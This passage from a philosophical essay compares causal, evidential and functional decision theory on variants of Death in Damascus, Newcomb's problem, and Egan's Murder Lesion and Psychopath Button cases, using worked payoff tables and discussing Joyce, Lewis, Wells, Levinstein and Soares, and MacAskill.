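In the earlier cases, CDT's advice depended on what the man believed about his own choice, so a causal theorist could try changing how deliberation works. That doesn't help here, because CDT ranks climbing Olympus below both other options whatever he believes about where Death is. Let *a*, *d* and *o* be his credences that Death is in Aleppo, in Damascus and on Olympus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth *a* + 1,001*d* + 500*o* more than climbing, and staying in Damascus is worth 1,001*a* + *d* + 500*o* more. Since the three credences add up to 1, both margins are at least 1.

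Climbing isn't ratifiable either. If the man is certain that he will climb, Olympus is worth 500 to him and each city is worth 1,000. If he deliberates as Skyrms describes, he ends up with his credence divided equally between the cities and values each at 500. He then goes to one of them, finds Death there and gets 0.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* mentions one possible exception, Spohn's one-boxing version of CDT. Schwarz's backup rule for problems without a stable end point might be another. If Death can foresee how an undecided man will break the tie, then under that rule being set on either city has a value of 0 and being set on Olympus has a value of 500, so he climbs Olympus. To avoid this result, a causal theorist would have to exclude dominated acts before applying the rule.

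EDT and FDT agents expect to meet Death wherever they go. They therefore value each city at 0 and Olympus at 500, and climb Olympus. If Death's mistakes are evenly divided between the other two places, both theories recommend climbing whenever he is right more than about 66.7% of the time. At 99% accuracy, climbing is worth 495 and each city is worth 10.

### What dominance holds fixed

A causal theorist can say that the climber made an elementary mistake, since he chose an act that was worse than both alternatives wherever Death was. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the same charge in Newcomb's problem by denying that dominance is a neutral test. They argue that every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance.

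| Theory | When one act dominates another | Result on Olympus |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | It is better in every state that the acts don't causally affect | Both cities dominate climbing |
| EDT | It has a higher expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it | Climbing dominates both cities |
| FDT | Switching the procedure's output to it is sometimes better and never worse, holding subjunctive dependencies fixed | Climbing dominates both cities |

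As in Newcomb's problem, the argument from causal dominance already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. One can accept this without accepting FDT. A dominance argument works only if the agent's choice makes no relevant difference to which state she is in, which is why it failed for the student whose studying helped her pass. The theories disagree about which differences are relevant.

The rival definitions are less convincing. On the evidential definition, refraining from smoking "dominates" smoking in the smoking lesion, but this only means that EDT prefers refraining. Causal dominance at least compares acts state by state, without using probabilities. FDT's definition makes a similar comparison on Olympus only if Death predicts perfectly. If he can make mistakes, someone who goes to a city may get 1,000 when a climber would have got −1, so climbing is sometimes worse.

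Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this when they apply their definition to a predictor who is right 99% of the time. They say switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. That is true on average, but when the predictor is wrong, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Their criticism therefore removes one argument for CDT without providing a comparable argument for FDT.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes parts of his referee report on their paper, Schwarz also thinks they misdescribe CDT. They say a causal theorist imagines the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when he imagines someone taking one box, he imagines her decision function producing that choice. This is a possible scenario in which the predictor has made a mistake. The reply works less well for a predictor who can't make mistakes, but a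 causal theorist can make the argument with a Death who is right 99% of the time, since the cities still dominate Olympus.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Because dominance can't settle the dispute, Yudkowsky and Soares compare what agents earn. If 1,000 CDT agents face Death on Olympus, they all die with nothing, while 1,000 agents who climb get 500 each.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis discussed the same argument about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis answered that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. Two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

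Lewis then looked for an argument that would force one-boxers to agree that a predictor can reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. But after this announcement, making that choice is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by the same standard, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently treat their higher earnings as proof that they are right, while two-boxers can consistently dismiss the difference.

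Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sides with the causal theorist. He points out that an agent's expected return is just her expected utility under EDT, so anyone who assumes that rational choices maximise expected return has assumed EDT. The argument is more persuasive as a claim that rationality best explains the difference in wealth. Wells answers that version with Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be richer because of their eye colour, and they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. Wells says that earnings are evidence of rationality only when the agents have had equal opportunities, which Newcomb's predictor doesn't give them.

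Wells also describes a problem in which he thinks EDT fails a fair test. A coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gains her nothing. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and controls a light so that EDT recommends paying whether she sees it on or off. An EDT agent foresees this and pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, so she loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent would do the same, because the coin doesn't depend on her procedure.

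*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* replies that the example could be any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Weatherson (2024) claims in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?* that for almost any two theories, there is some case in which followers of one earn more on average than followers of the other.

On Olympus, a causal theorist can say that the climber was lucky in where Death went. If Death is on the mountain, going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and climbing Olympus are worth 1,000, 1,000 and 500. If Death is in Aleppo, they are worth 0, 1,000 and −1. So no act is worth less when Death is on the mountain, and two are worth more. But this isn't quite the defence that Lewis gave, because the man who dies in Aleppo can't say that the prize was never available to him. According to CDT, he would have become immortal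 if he had stayed in Damascus.

*Newcomb University* is a dialogue in which a causal theorist called Causey gets electric shocks. It notes that a defender could say that all the outcomes typically available to agents like Causey involve a shock. On Olympus, that defence would require a sense of "available" that excludes life in the other city, and CDT doesn't provide one.

Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, gives causal theorists another way to connect rationality with money. We judge an investor by what his decisions added to his fortune, not by how much he inherited. Similarly, one-boxers inherit $1 million from the predictor and then waste $1,000. In a choice between two acts, an agent should imagine having chosen each in turn, work out how much more the other would have earned, and choose the act that wastes less.

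Olympus has three acts, and the result depends on how we extend this measure to them. If we compare the acts in pairs, each city beats Olympus. A man who finds Death in Aleppo would have lost another dollar by climbing, whereas a climber would have gained $500 by going to Aleppo. If we instead compare each act with its best alternative, the man should climb, because he wastes $500 by climbing and $1,000 by going to either city. Gallow accepts a slightly different theory for choices between three or more options. It would be odd for a causal theorist to extend the measure in a way that recommends a dominated act.

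### What makes a problem fair

Everyone agrees that it is sometimes unfair to judge decision theories by how much their followers earn. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better because it was offered better options, so its meals are no evidence for CDT.

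Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a predictor who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They informally call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. A predictor who punishes people for using CDT is unfair, but one who punishes two-boxers isn't, because anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box. Death on Olympus is fair by this standard, because a man who climbs will meet Death and talk to the gods whatever his reason for climbing.

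Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the game seems to pass the informal test, but they consider it unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find such a matching problem in general, or whether one always exists. Olympus avoids this difficulty because Death predicts the behaviour of whoever is in front of him.

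Schwarz's more basic objection is that causal and evidential theorists will disagree about which problems are fair. A causal theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential theorist can interpret "depends" in terms of evidence, and EDT will then often do better. Schwarz can see only a "special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, and even then he doubts that they do better in all of them.

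He also describes a problem, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

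Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a fair comparison would give the CDT agent a father who followed CDT, in which case the agent would probably never have been born. But this reply relies on the kind of matching they admit they can't define. It also doesn't remove the intuition that a man who already exists has no reason to make himself miserable.

Fairness is hard to use as a defence of the earnings test because Death can apply the same rule to everybody without giving everybody the same opportunities. His rule sends him to a city for some people and to the mountain for others. Wells requires that people face equal circumstances when they choose, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the rule respond to what people do. Their requirement makes sense if an agent can be credited with the forecast of her own behaviour, which causal theorists deny.

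### For someone who already takes both boxes

The causal dominance of climbing alone adds nothing to Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is dominated too. Suppose we close the road to Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then better than climbing by $1 if Death is in Aleppo and by $500 if he is on Olympus, but people who go to Aleppo get $0 and climbers get $500. A two-boxer who already accepts getting nearly $1 million less on average than one-boxers has no new reason to worry about getting $500 less than climbers.

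Reopening the road creates a difficulty that Newcomb's problem lacks. CDT rules out the mountain but doesn't settle whether the man should go to Damascus or Aleppo, because that choice is unstable.

The case may also be a problem for people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem without being fully committed to CDT. The natural thought is that the man will die wherever he goes, so he might as well die where he can talk to the gods. Anyone who reasons this way treats Death's location as varying with the man's choice, just as a one-boxer treats the contents of the box as varying with hers. If they still take both boxes, they have to explain why they accept this reasoning in one case and not the other. A committed causal theorist can reject it in both, but then has to tell a man who is sure to die that he should give up the conversation and save his money.

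## Murder Lesion: a lesion case that is also unstable

Death in Damascus and its variants need someone who can predict people's choices, and a causal theorist can always doubt that anyone could do so that well. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007) describes two cases that replace the predictor with an ordinary common cause like the smoking lesion.

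In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him and very badly if she misses. She has practised, her gun is reliable and Alfred is a large, slow target, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to make people attempt murder and ruins their aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

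In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He doesn't think he is a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot and for Paul to press. He acknowledges that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but reports that nearly everyone agrees about Paul.

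### Turning one lesion into the other

In the smoking lesion, the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Egan's lesion causes people to shoot and also causes *shooting* to have bad effects. The forum post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* makes the same change to the smoking story. In its version, a rare gene makes people smoke and makes them vulnerable to cancer if they do, so they can protect themselves by not smoking.

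CDT recommends smoking only if the gene is rare. Suppose the utilities are the same as in the smoking lesion, and smoking raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points in people with the gene. A CDT agent then smokes as long as her credence that she has the gene is below about 0.1%, even if nearly everyone who smokes has it. An EDT agent refrains, which looks sensible here, unlike in the smoking lesion.

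Egan thinks CDT goes wrong because it combines two ideas that can conflict. One is that you should do what you expect to bring about the best results. The other is that you should compare your options while holding fixed your present beliefs about what causes what. Mary presently believes that she would hit Alfred if she shot, but if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would expect to miss. CDT uses her present belief, and Egan thinks this leads her to do something she can confidently expect to turn out badly.

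Egan gives two more examples. A time traveller wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria, and can either smuggle it out or try to prevent the fire. She knows the fire happened, so she knows any attempt to prevent it will fail. But before she decides, she may still believe that she *would* succeed if she tried, because she has skilled accomplices and plenty of time to plan. In the other example, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. You should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs. Egan claims that CDT gives the wrong advice in both cases. He was a causal theorist until he thought of such examples, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

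### Joyce's numbers

*Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) defends CDT using a numerical version of Murder Lesion. Alfred is now a despot, and Mary cares only about what happens to her country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. The lesion is present in 20% of people. Of those, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows:

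| | With the lesion | Without the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 160, who all miss | 80, who all hit |
| Abstain | 40 | 720 |

Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, compared with about 5.3% of those who abstain. Under EDT, shooting is therefore worth 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, and abstaining is worth 0, so Mary abstains.

Under CDT, she uses her overall credence *p* that she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 10 − 40*p*. At the start *p* is 0.2, which makes shooting worth 2. If *p* is above 0.25, abstaining is better.

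A commenter on the forum post points to a useful distinction from epidemiology, between the average effect of a treatment on everybody and its effect on the people who actually take it. In Joyce's population, the average effect of shooting is +2, the figure CDT starts with. Its effect on the 240 people who shoot is −16.7, since they would each have got 0 by abstaining. But if the 760 people who abstain had shot, they would have gained about 7.9 on average, because 720 of them would have hit. Shooting is therefore bad for the kind of person who does it, though it would benefit the others, and Mary doesn't yet know which kind she is.

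### Why Joyce thinks CDT doesn't tell her to shoot

Schwarz thinks Egan's button case draws attention to an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence, and Joyce relies on a connection of this sort. Joyce agrees with Egan that it would be wrong for Mary to shoot straight away, but denies that CDT tells her to. He compares her with a blackjack player who has seen only one of her two cards and calculates that she should ask for a third. The calculation may be correct, but the player would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her second card for free.

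Mary's assessment that shooting is worth 2 plays the same role as the second card. Like the man in Damascus, she should treat it as evidence of what she will do, and so of whether she has the lesion. She reaches deliberational equilibrium when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.25 and both acts are worth 0.

Joyce recognises an exception, in which a chance device in Mary's brain gives her the lesion with probability 0.2 at the moment she acts. Finding that shooting looks better then gives her no evidence about whether she will have the lesion, so her credence stays at 0.2 and CDT recommends shooting. Joyce thinks this advice is correct. It is the same gamble she would face if she knew she had no lesion but her gun misfired 20% of the time. Murder Lesion can threaten CDT only if Mary's assessment of shooting is evidence about the lesion.

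Joyce lists four ways in which the lesion might be connected with what she does:

- It influences her act only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
- It causes her act directly, whatever she wants.
- Her desires cause her act, but having the lesion is correlated with freely choosing to shoot.
- It keeps influencing her beliefs and desires as she deliberates, but she will still do whatever she finally judges best.

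Provided that her assessment remains evidence about the lesion, her credence in the lesion at equilibrium is 0.25 in every case, but her credence that she will shoot can differ. In the third case, shooting and abstaining remain as strong evidence about the lesion as they were before she deliberated, so her credence in the lesion is still 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she abstains. If *s* is her credence that she will shoot, then (2/3)*s* + (1/19)(1 − *s*) must equal 1/4, so *s* is 9/28, or about 32%. In the second case, people with and without the lesion would still shoot at rates of 80% and 10%, so her credence that she will shoot is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5%. Joyce doubts that the agent can think of herself as free in the second case.

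*Cheating Death in Damascus* claims that a CDT agent will shoot with 25% probability however strong the correlation is. This confuses the agent's credence that she has the lesion with her credence that she will shoot. The two credences are sure to match only when the correlation is almost perfect.

### Choosing an act she will regret

Joyce holds that Mary, at equilibrium, may shoot, abstain, or decide by tossing a coin of any bias. He writes, "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" Neither shooting nor abstaining is ratifiable, so she will regret whichever she chooses, but Joyce doesn't think this rules out either act.

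Joyce's reason is that she can't be sure her regret will be justified. If she decides to shoot, she will probably come to believe that she has the lesion, but at equilibrium she thinks there is only a 25% chance that she has it, and regretting the shot would be warranted only if she does. There is a 75% chance that she doesn't have it and that regretting abstention would be warranted. A mistaken shot would lose her 30 and a missed opportunity would lose her 10, so the expected losses are 0.25 × 30 and 0.75 × 10, both 7.5. Joyce concludes that she has already taken her future regrets into account by the time she compares the two acts.

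He supports this with a case that Egan discusses and credits to Anil Gupta. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to smoke either one would be slightly better off smoking the other, and much worse off smoking neither. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did. Not smoking is the only ratifiable choice, but someone with a strong urge to smoke would be crazy to abstain for that reason.

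Many readers still feel that Mary shouldn't shoot. Joyce gives this intuition little weight because psychologists have found many stable and widely shared errors in how people evaluate choices. People tend to be too cautious when one option preserves the status quo and the other is a risky attempt to improve on it. To test this, he redescribes the problem so that life is good, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, which would be worth −10. Killing him would prevent this, for a payoff of 0, and shooting and missing would lead to −40. All three payoffs are 10 lower than before, so the choice hasn't changed, but some people are much less comfortable letting the ten die.

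This is a good reason to distrust confident intuitions about the original numbers, where a third of the people who shoot succeed, but it is a weaker reason when the correlation is extreme. Joyce considers an equilibrium at which 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 0.1% of people without it do. Anyone who shoots can then be about 99.7% sure of missing. He still thinks both acts are permissible, because people who abstain almost always pass up an opportunity to kill Alfred. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people have the lesion, matching Mary's credences at equilibrium. About 250 people shoot and miss, losing about 7,500 in total. The other 750 or so abstain, and would have gained about 7,500 in total if they had shot.

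The totals balance only if we count what the abstainers would have gained by shooting, holding fixed that they have no lesion. Joyce is entitled to do this as a causal theorist, but someone who doubts CDT will compare the shooters' actual losses with the 0 that each abstainer received. Joyce suspects that people resist his conclusion because they can't imagine an almost perfect correlation and a free choice at the same time. That may be true, but it doesn't make shooting more attractive.

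*Cheating Death in Damascus* objects that when the correlation is almost perfect, CDT agents receive −7.5 on average, when they could have had 0 by never shooting. This figure assumes that 25% of them shoot and miss. In a population where only 20% have the lesion, the average can't fall below −6, even if all of those people shoot and nobody else does. A single agent may have good reason to raise her credence in the lesion to 0.25 if her attraction to shooting sets her apart from other people. But if everyone deliberated as Joyce recommends and reached the same equilibrium, reaching it would not be evidence of the lesion. Their credence should then stay at 0.2, and under CDT they should all shoot.

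### Other ways to respond to Egan

Some philosophers have taken Egan's cases as a reason to revise CDT. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds them compelling and proposes a theory meant to accommodate them while staying as close to CDT as possible. Gallow's revised CDT favours acts that are a sign of their own good effects, and its advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act. For Mary, shooting is a sign that she will do 16.7 worse than if she had abstained, and abstaining is a sign that she will do 7.9 worse than if she had shot, so she should abstain. This is the answer Egan wanted, and the theory still permits smoking in the ordinary smoking lesion.

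Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does, and so add nothing to the case against it. This seems right about the complaint that shooters do badly on average, since two-boxers already accept doing badly on average in Newcomb's problem. But two-boxers can reply that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done. Mary can't defend shooting in that way, because shooting is better only if she has no lesion. Egan's cases therefore test how CDT should handle instability, which Newcomb's problem does not.

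### Where FDT puts the lesion

FDT's recommendation in Murder Lesion isn't obvious. The simplest approach would be to take CDT's graph, in which the lesion influences the act, and replace the act with FDT(P,G), the output of the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT would then give the same answer as CDT. Levinstein and Soares would then have to explain why their theory does no better than the one they criticise.

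They reply that this graph is impossible. FDT(P,G) is a fixed function, so its output depends only on the credences, graph and utilities it is given. A lesion can't change that output any more than a faulty circuit can change the sum of 6288 and 1048. The circuit can make a calculator display the wrong number, and the lesion can make a person act against FDT's recommendation. If the lesion influences who shoots, it must do so without changing the function's output.

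The argument does not rule out that the lesion changes the function's inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares relied on this in the smoking lesion, where people with and without the lesion had different utilities. Joyce stipulates Mary's utilities, but the lesion could still influence her credences, as in the first and fourth items on his list.

Levinstein and Soares choose a different model, though they acknowledge that other models may have other solutions. In their model, everybody has one of two built-in algorithms. With probability *y*, one makes its owner shoot and the other makes its owner abstain, whatever FDT recommends. Otherwise, both follow FDT's recommendation. People with the lesion have the shooting algorithm with probability *x*, and people without it have the abstaining algorithm with probability *x*.

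When FDT compares its two possible outputs, it can ignore the cases in which the person doesn't follow its output. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − *y*, the chance that she has the lesion is still 0.2, because she follows FDT's output equally often with and without the lesion. Shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 in those cases. The output "shoot" is therefore worth 2(1 − *y*) more than "abstain", so FDT recommends shooting.

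Suppose *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.5. The results for 1,000 people are as follows.

| | FDT recommends shooting | FDT recommends abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot and miss | 190 | 90 |
| Shoot and hit | 440 | 40 |
| Abstain | 370 | 870 |
| Average payoff for everyone | −1.3 | −2.3 |

If FDT recommends shooting, the 630 people who shoot average about −2.1 and the 370 who abstain get 0. Yet the population as a whole does better than it would if FDT recommended abstaining. FDT's recommendation determines what 500 people do, of whom 100 have the lesion and 400 don't. If they shoot, those with the lesion lose 3,000 in total and those without it gain 4,000.

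### An excuse that causal theorists also use

Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they say this is only because of factors that FDT doesn't control. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem say much the same about missing out on the predictor's million. Their paper also criticises CDT agents for doing worse than people who never shoot, but FDT agents in this model do worse than those people too.

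Levinstein and Soares can answer that policies are the right thing to compare. In their model, recommending "shoot" raises the average for the whole population by 1, whereas two-boxing lowers the average in Newcomb's problem. This difference between the two excuses is real, but it relies on FDT's view of what an agent controls, and in this model it gives FDT no advantage over CDT. Everyone reaches the same conclusion with or without the lesion, so reaching it isn't evidence of the lesion. Mary's credence therefore stays at 0.2, and CDT also recommends shooting. Their version, which Joyce had already set aside as harmless, lacks the instability that made the case interesting.

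The model is also hard to reconcile with Joyce's statistics. If FDT recommends shooting and everyone receives its advice, no values of *x* and *y* can make 80% of people with the lesion shoot but only 10% of the others. If FDT recommends abstaining, setting *x* to about 0.89 and *y* to 0.9 produces both figures. An FDT agent could still belong to a population in which most people conclude that they should not shoot, but the statistics would then describe people who reason differently from her.

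Joyce writes that not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger and that the lesion fortifies people's nerve, which suggests another model. Suppose that if FDT recommends shooting, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it manage to shoot. Out of 1,000 people, 160 then miss and 80 hit, which produces exactly Joyce's statistics and an average payoff of −4. If FDT recommends abstaining, nobody shoots and the average payoff is 0, so FDT now recommends that Mary not shoot. CDT gives the same recommendation if her real choice is whether to *try* to shoot, since trying is worth −4 on average and is no evidence that she has the lesion.

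Levinstein and Soares are right that Joyce's description doesn't settle how FDT and the lesion jointly produce an act, and it isn't a flaw in a theory to need more information. But FDT's answer here depends on whether the lesion replaces a person's decision or only helps her carry it out, and someone in Mary's position would be unlikely to know which. She could assign a credence to each model and work out the average, as FDT allows when the graph is uncertain. With these numbers, she would shoot only if she were more than 80% confident in the first model, because shooting gains 1 in that model and loses 4 in the second.

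### Why the psychopath is different from the assassin

For Psychopath Button, *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that the common cause, psychopathy, is a disposition to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A person's decision procedure determines how she would act, so whether she is a psychopath depends on the procedure's output. The FDT graph therefore has an arrow from the procedure to psychopathy, whereas the graph for Murder Lesion has no arrow from the procedure to the lesion.

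When Paul imagines his procedure outputting "press", he must also imagine that he is a psychopath and that the button will kill him, so he doesn't press it. Levinstein and Soares grant that he was born either a psychopath or not and that pressing the button can't cause him to become one. But on their account, part of not being a psychopath is not being the kind of person who would press such a button.

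Suppose getting rid of psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul and dying is worth −500. If his credence that he is a psychopath is *q*, pressing is worth 10 − 510*q* under CDT, so he is indifferent when *q* is about 2%. If only psychopaths press, and almost nobody who refrains is one, a CDT agent ends deliberation about 2% confident that he will press. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this result close to right, though on Joyce's view pressing is still permissible. An FDT agent always refrains, because he compares −500 for pressing with 0 for refraining.

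This explanation is appealing because most people would say that anyone who would press the button is probably a psychopath. But the explanation depends on what psychopathy is. Levinstein and Soares say in a note that one could instead model psychopathy as they modelled the lesion, as a condition that bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls what he does. If 1% of people have the condition, pressing is worth 10 − 510 × 0.01 = 4.9 whenever Paul's reasoning is in control, so FDT tells him to press.

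The intuition that Paul shouldn't press doesn't seem to depend on which of these accounts is correct. A defender of FDT could reply that on the second account, ordinary people who followed FDT would press too, so Paul has no reason to think that only a psychopath would press. That is true, but Egan stipulated that Paul is confident of this, so the second account changes the case in the same way that the algorithms changed Joyce's.

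## A Death who goes by a gene: the line between predictors and lesions

In Psychopath Button, FDT's answer depended on whether psychopathy was part of a person's decision procedure or a condition that bypassed it. The same question arises about predictors. An FDT agent stays in Damascus because Death's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, and smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on it. But some predictors might work like lesions, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes one.

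A blue-eyed agent faces Newcomb's problem. She knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that this predictor looks only at eye colour. The output of her decision procedure does not affect her eye colour, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

That answer seems right, but it appears to conflict with the paper's claim that a reliable Death's decision depends on the agent's algorithm "regardless of the means he employs". The eye-colour predictor is right about 99% of blue-eyed people, so it too has a good record. For both claims to be true, a reliable predictor needs more than that. He must be one who would have forecast the other choice if the agent's procedure had output it. The man in Damascus may know that Death has never missed anyone without knowing whether Death is reliable in this sense.

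Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a note that FDT needs a general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, but add that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. This works if the predictor goes by eye colour, because she can look in a mirror and infer that it expected her to take both boxes. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the forecast. But EDT also recommends taking both boxes once she has looked, so the case doesn't separate the theories. If the predictor uses a trait she can't observe, her choice is evidence about the forecast, as it would be if the predictor had simulated her, so she can't tell from the probabilities alone which method it used.

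### A gene instead of an appointment book

Suppose Death relies on a gene instead of his appointment book. 40% of people carry the gene, and nobody can detect it in himself. When Death announces himself in Damascus, 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers flee to Aleppo. Death therefore waits in Aleppo for carriers and in Damascus for the rest. The man values his life at 1,000 and avoiding the trip at 1. The results for 1,000 people are as follows.

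| | Carriers (Death in Aleppo) | Everyone else (Death in Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | 360 die | 60 live |
| Stay | 40 live | 540 die |

Death finds nine people in ten. Of the 420 who flee, 60 (14.3%) live, and of the 580 who stay, 40 (6.9%) live. Under EDT, fleeing is worth 142 and staying 69, so the man flees. An EDT agent stayed when Death was equally reliable in both cities, but this Death is more often wrong about people who flee.

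Under CDT, the man evaluates both acts using his credence *g* that he has the gene. Staying is worth 1,000*g*, and fleeing is worth 1,000(1 − *g*) − 1. He starts with *g* at 0.4, so staying is worth 400 and fleeing 599. But as he becomes more confident that he will flee, he has more reason to think that he has the gene and that Death is in Aleppo. He reaches deliberational equilibrium when *g* is 0.4995 and each act is worth 499.5. If his choice is still as strong a sign of the gene as it is in the population, he is then about 55% confident that he will flee.

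FDT's answer depends on how the gene gets people to flee. Suppose it bypasses their reasoning, as the lesion does in Levinstein and Soares's model of Murder Lesion. One person in ten, with or without the gene, acts on his decision procedure. The other carriers either flee without thinking (80% of all carriers) or freeze (10%), and the other non-carriers all freeze. If the procedure outputs "flee", this produces exactly the statistics in the table. Among people who act on their decision procedure, 40% have the gene whatever the procedure outputs. Staying is therefore worth 400 and fleeing 599, so an FDT agent flees, whereas he would have stayed if Death had simulated him.

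If the man knew that he was one of the people who act on their reasoning, his choice would give him no evidence about the gene. EDT and CDT would then give the same values as FDT. EDT's figures of 142 and 69 are for someone who doesn't know this about himself.

For such a person, raising the fare to 100 makes EDT and FDT disagree. Under EDT, fleeing is worth 43 and staying is still worth 69, so he stays. Under FDT, fleeing is worth 500 and staying is worth 400, so he flees. FDT gives the better advice, since 600 out of 1,000 people would live if everyone fled and only 400 if everyone stayed. EDT undervalues fleeing because fleeing is a sign of the gene, even though his choice doesn't affect whether he has it. Critics make the same complaint about EDT in the smoking lesion.

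FDT gives a stranger result if the gene works through what people want, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares modelled the smoking lesion. Carriers and non-carriers then run different procedures, and nobody can tell by introspection which one he is running. A carrier's procedure controls his act only if he has the gene, in which case Death is in Aleppo, so its best output is "stay". A non-carrier's procedure controls his act only if he lacks the gene, in which case Death is in Damascus, so its best output is "flee". All FDT agents would therefore escape without knowing where Death was, unless they cared more about satisfying their tastes than about surviving. This implausible result comes from a flaw in the model, which lets each man choose as though he knew which procedure he was running. The flaw caused no obvious problem when the choice was only whether to smoke.

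### From a gene to a questionnaire to a simulation

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the common cause in Death in Damascus is the agent's "predisposition". A gene for fleeing is a predisposition too, so a CDT agent can use the same graph whether Death reads genes or simulates people. An FDT agent has to work out how much of the predisposition is its own decision procedure.

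Suppose Death replaces the gene test with a questionnaire that the man filled in weeks ago. If it asked where he was born and whether he gets seasick, it works like the gene. If it asked where he would go if Death came for him in Damascus, and he thought about it honestly, his answer was an output of the procedure he is using now. Most questionnaires would fall between these two.

We can represent the range of methods by varying the chance that Death's forecast follows the procedure's output. Otherwise, the forecast follows the gene. The fare is again 1.

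| Death's method | Chance that the forecast follows the procedure | FDT value of staying | FDT value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene test | 0 | 400 | 599 |
| Mixed questionnaire | 0.5 | 200 | 299 |
| Imperfect simulation | 0.99 | 4 | 5 |
| Perfect simulation | 1 | 0 | −1 |

FDT recommends fleeing until the chance reaches 0.995, when both acts are worth 2. The threshold is high because the fare is tiny compared with the benefit of going where Death waits for fewer people. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box as soon as the chance is above 0.001.

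If the man knows his answers to the questionnaire and how Death scores them, he knows which city Death is in. All three theories agree that he should go to the other one. Neal discusses a similar case, a story about a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

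William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting people resemble the gene test. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. It might also know what the agent has done before, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for believing FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

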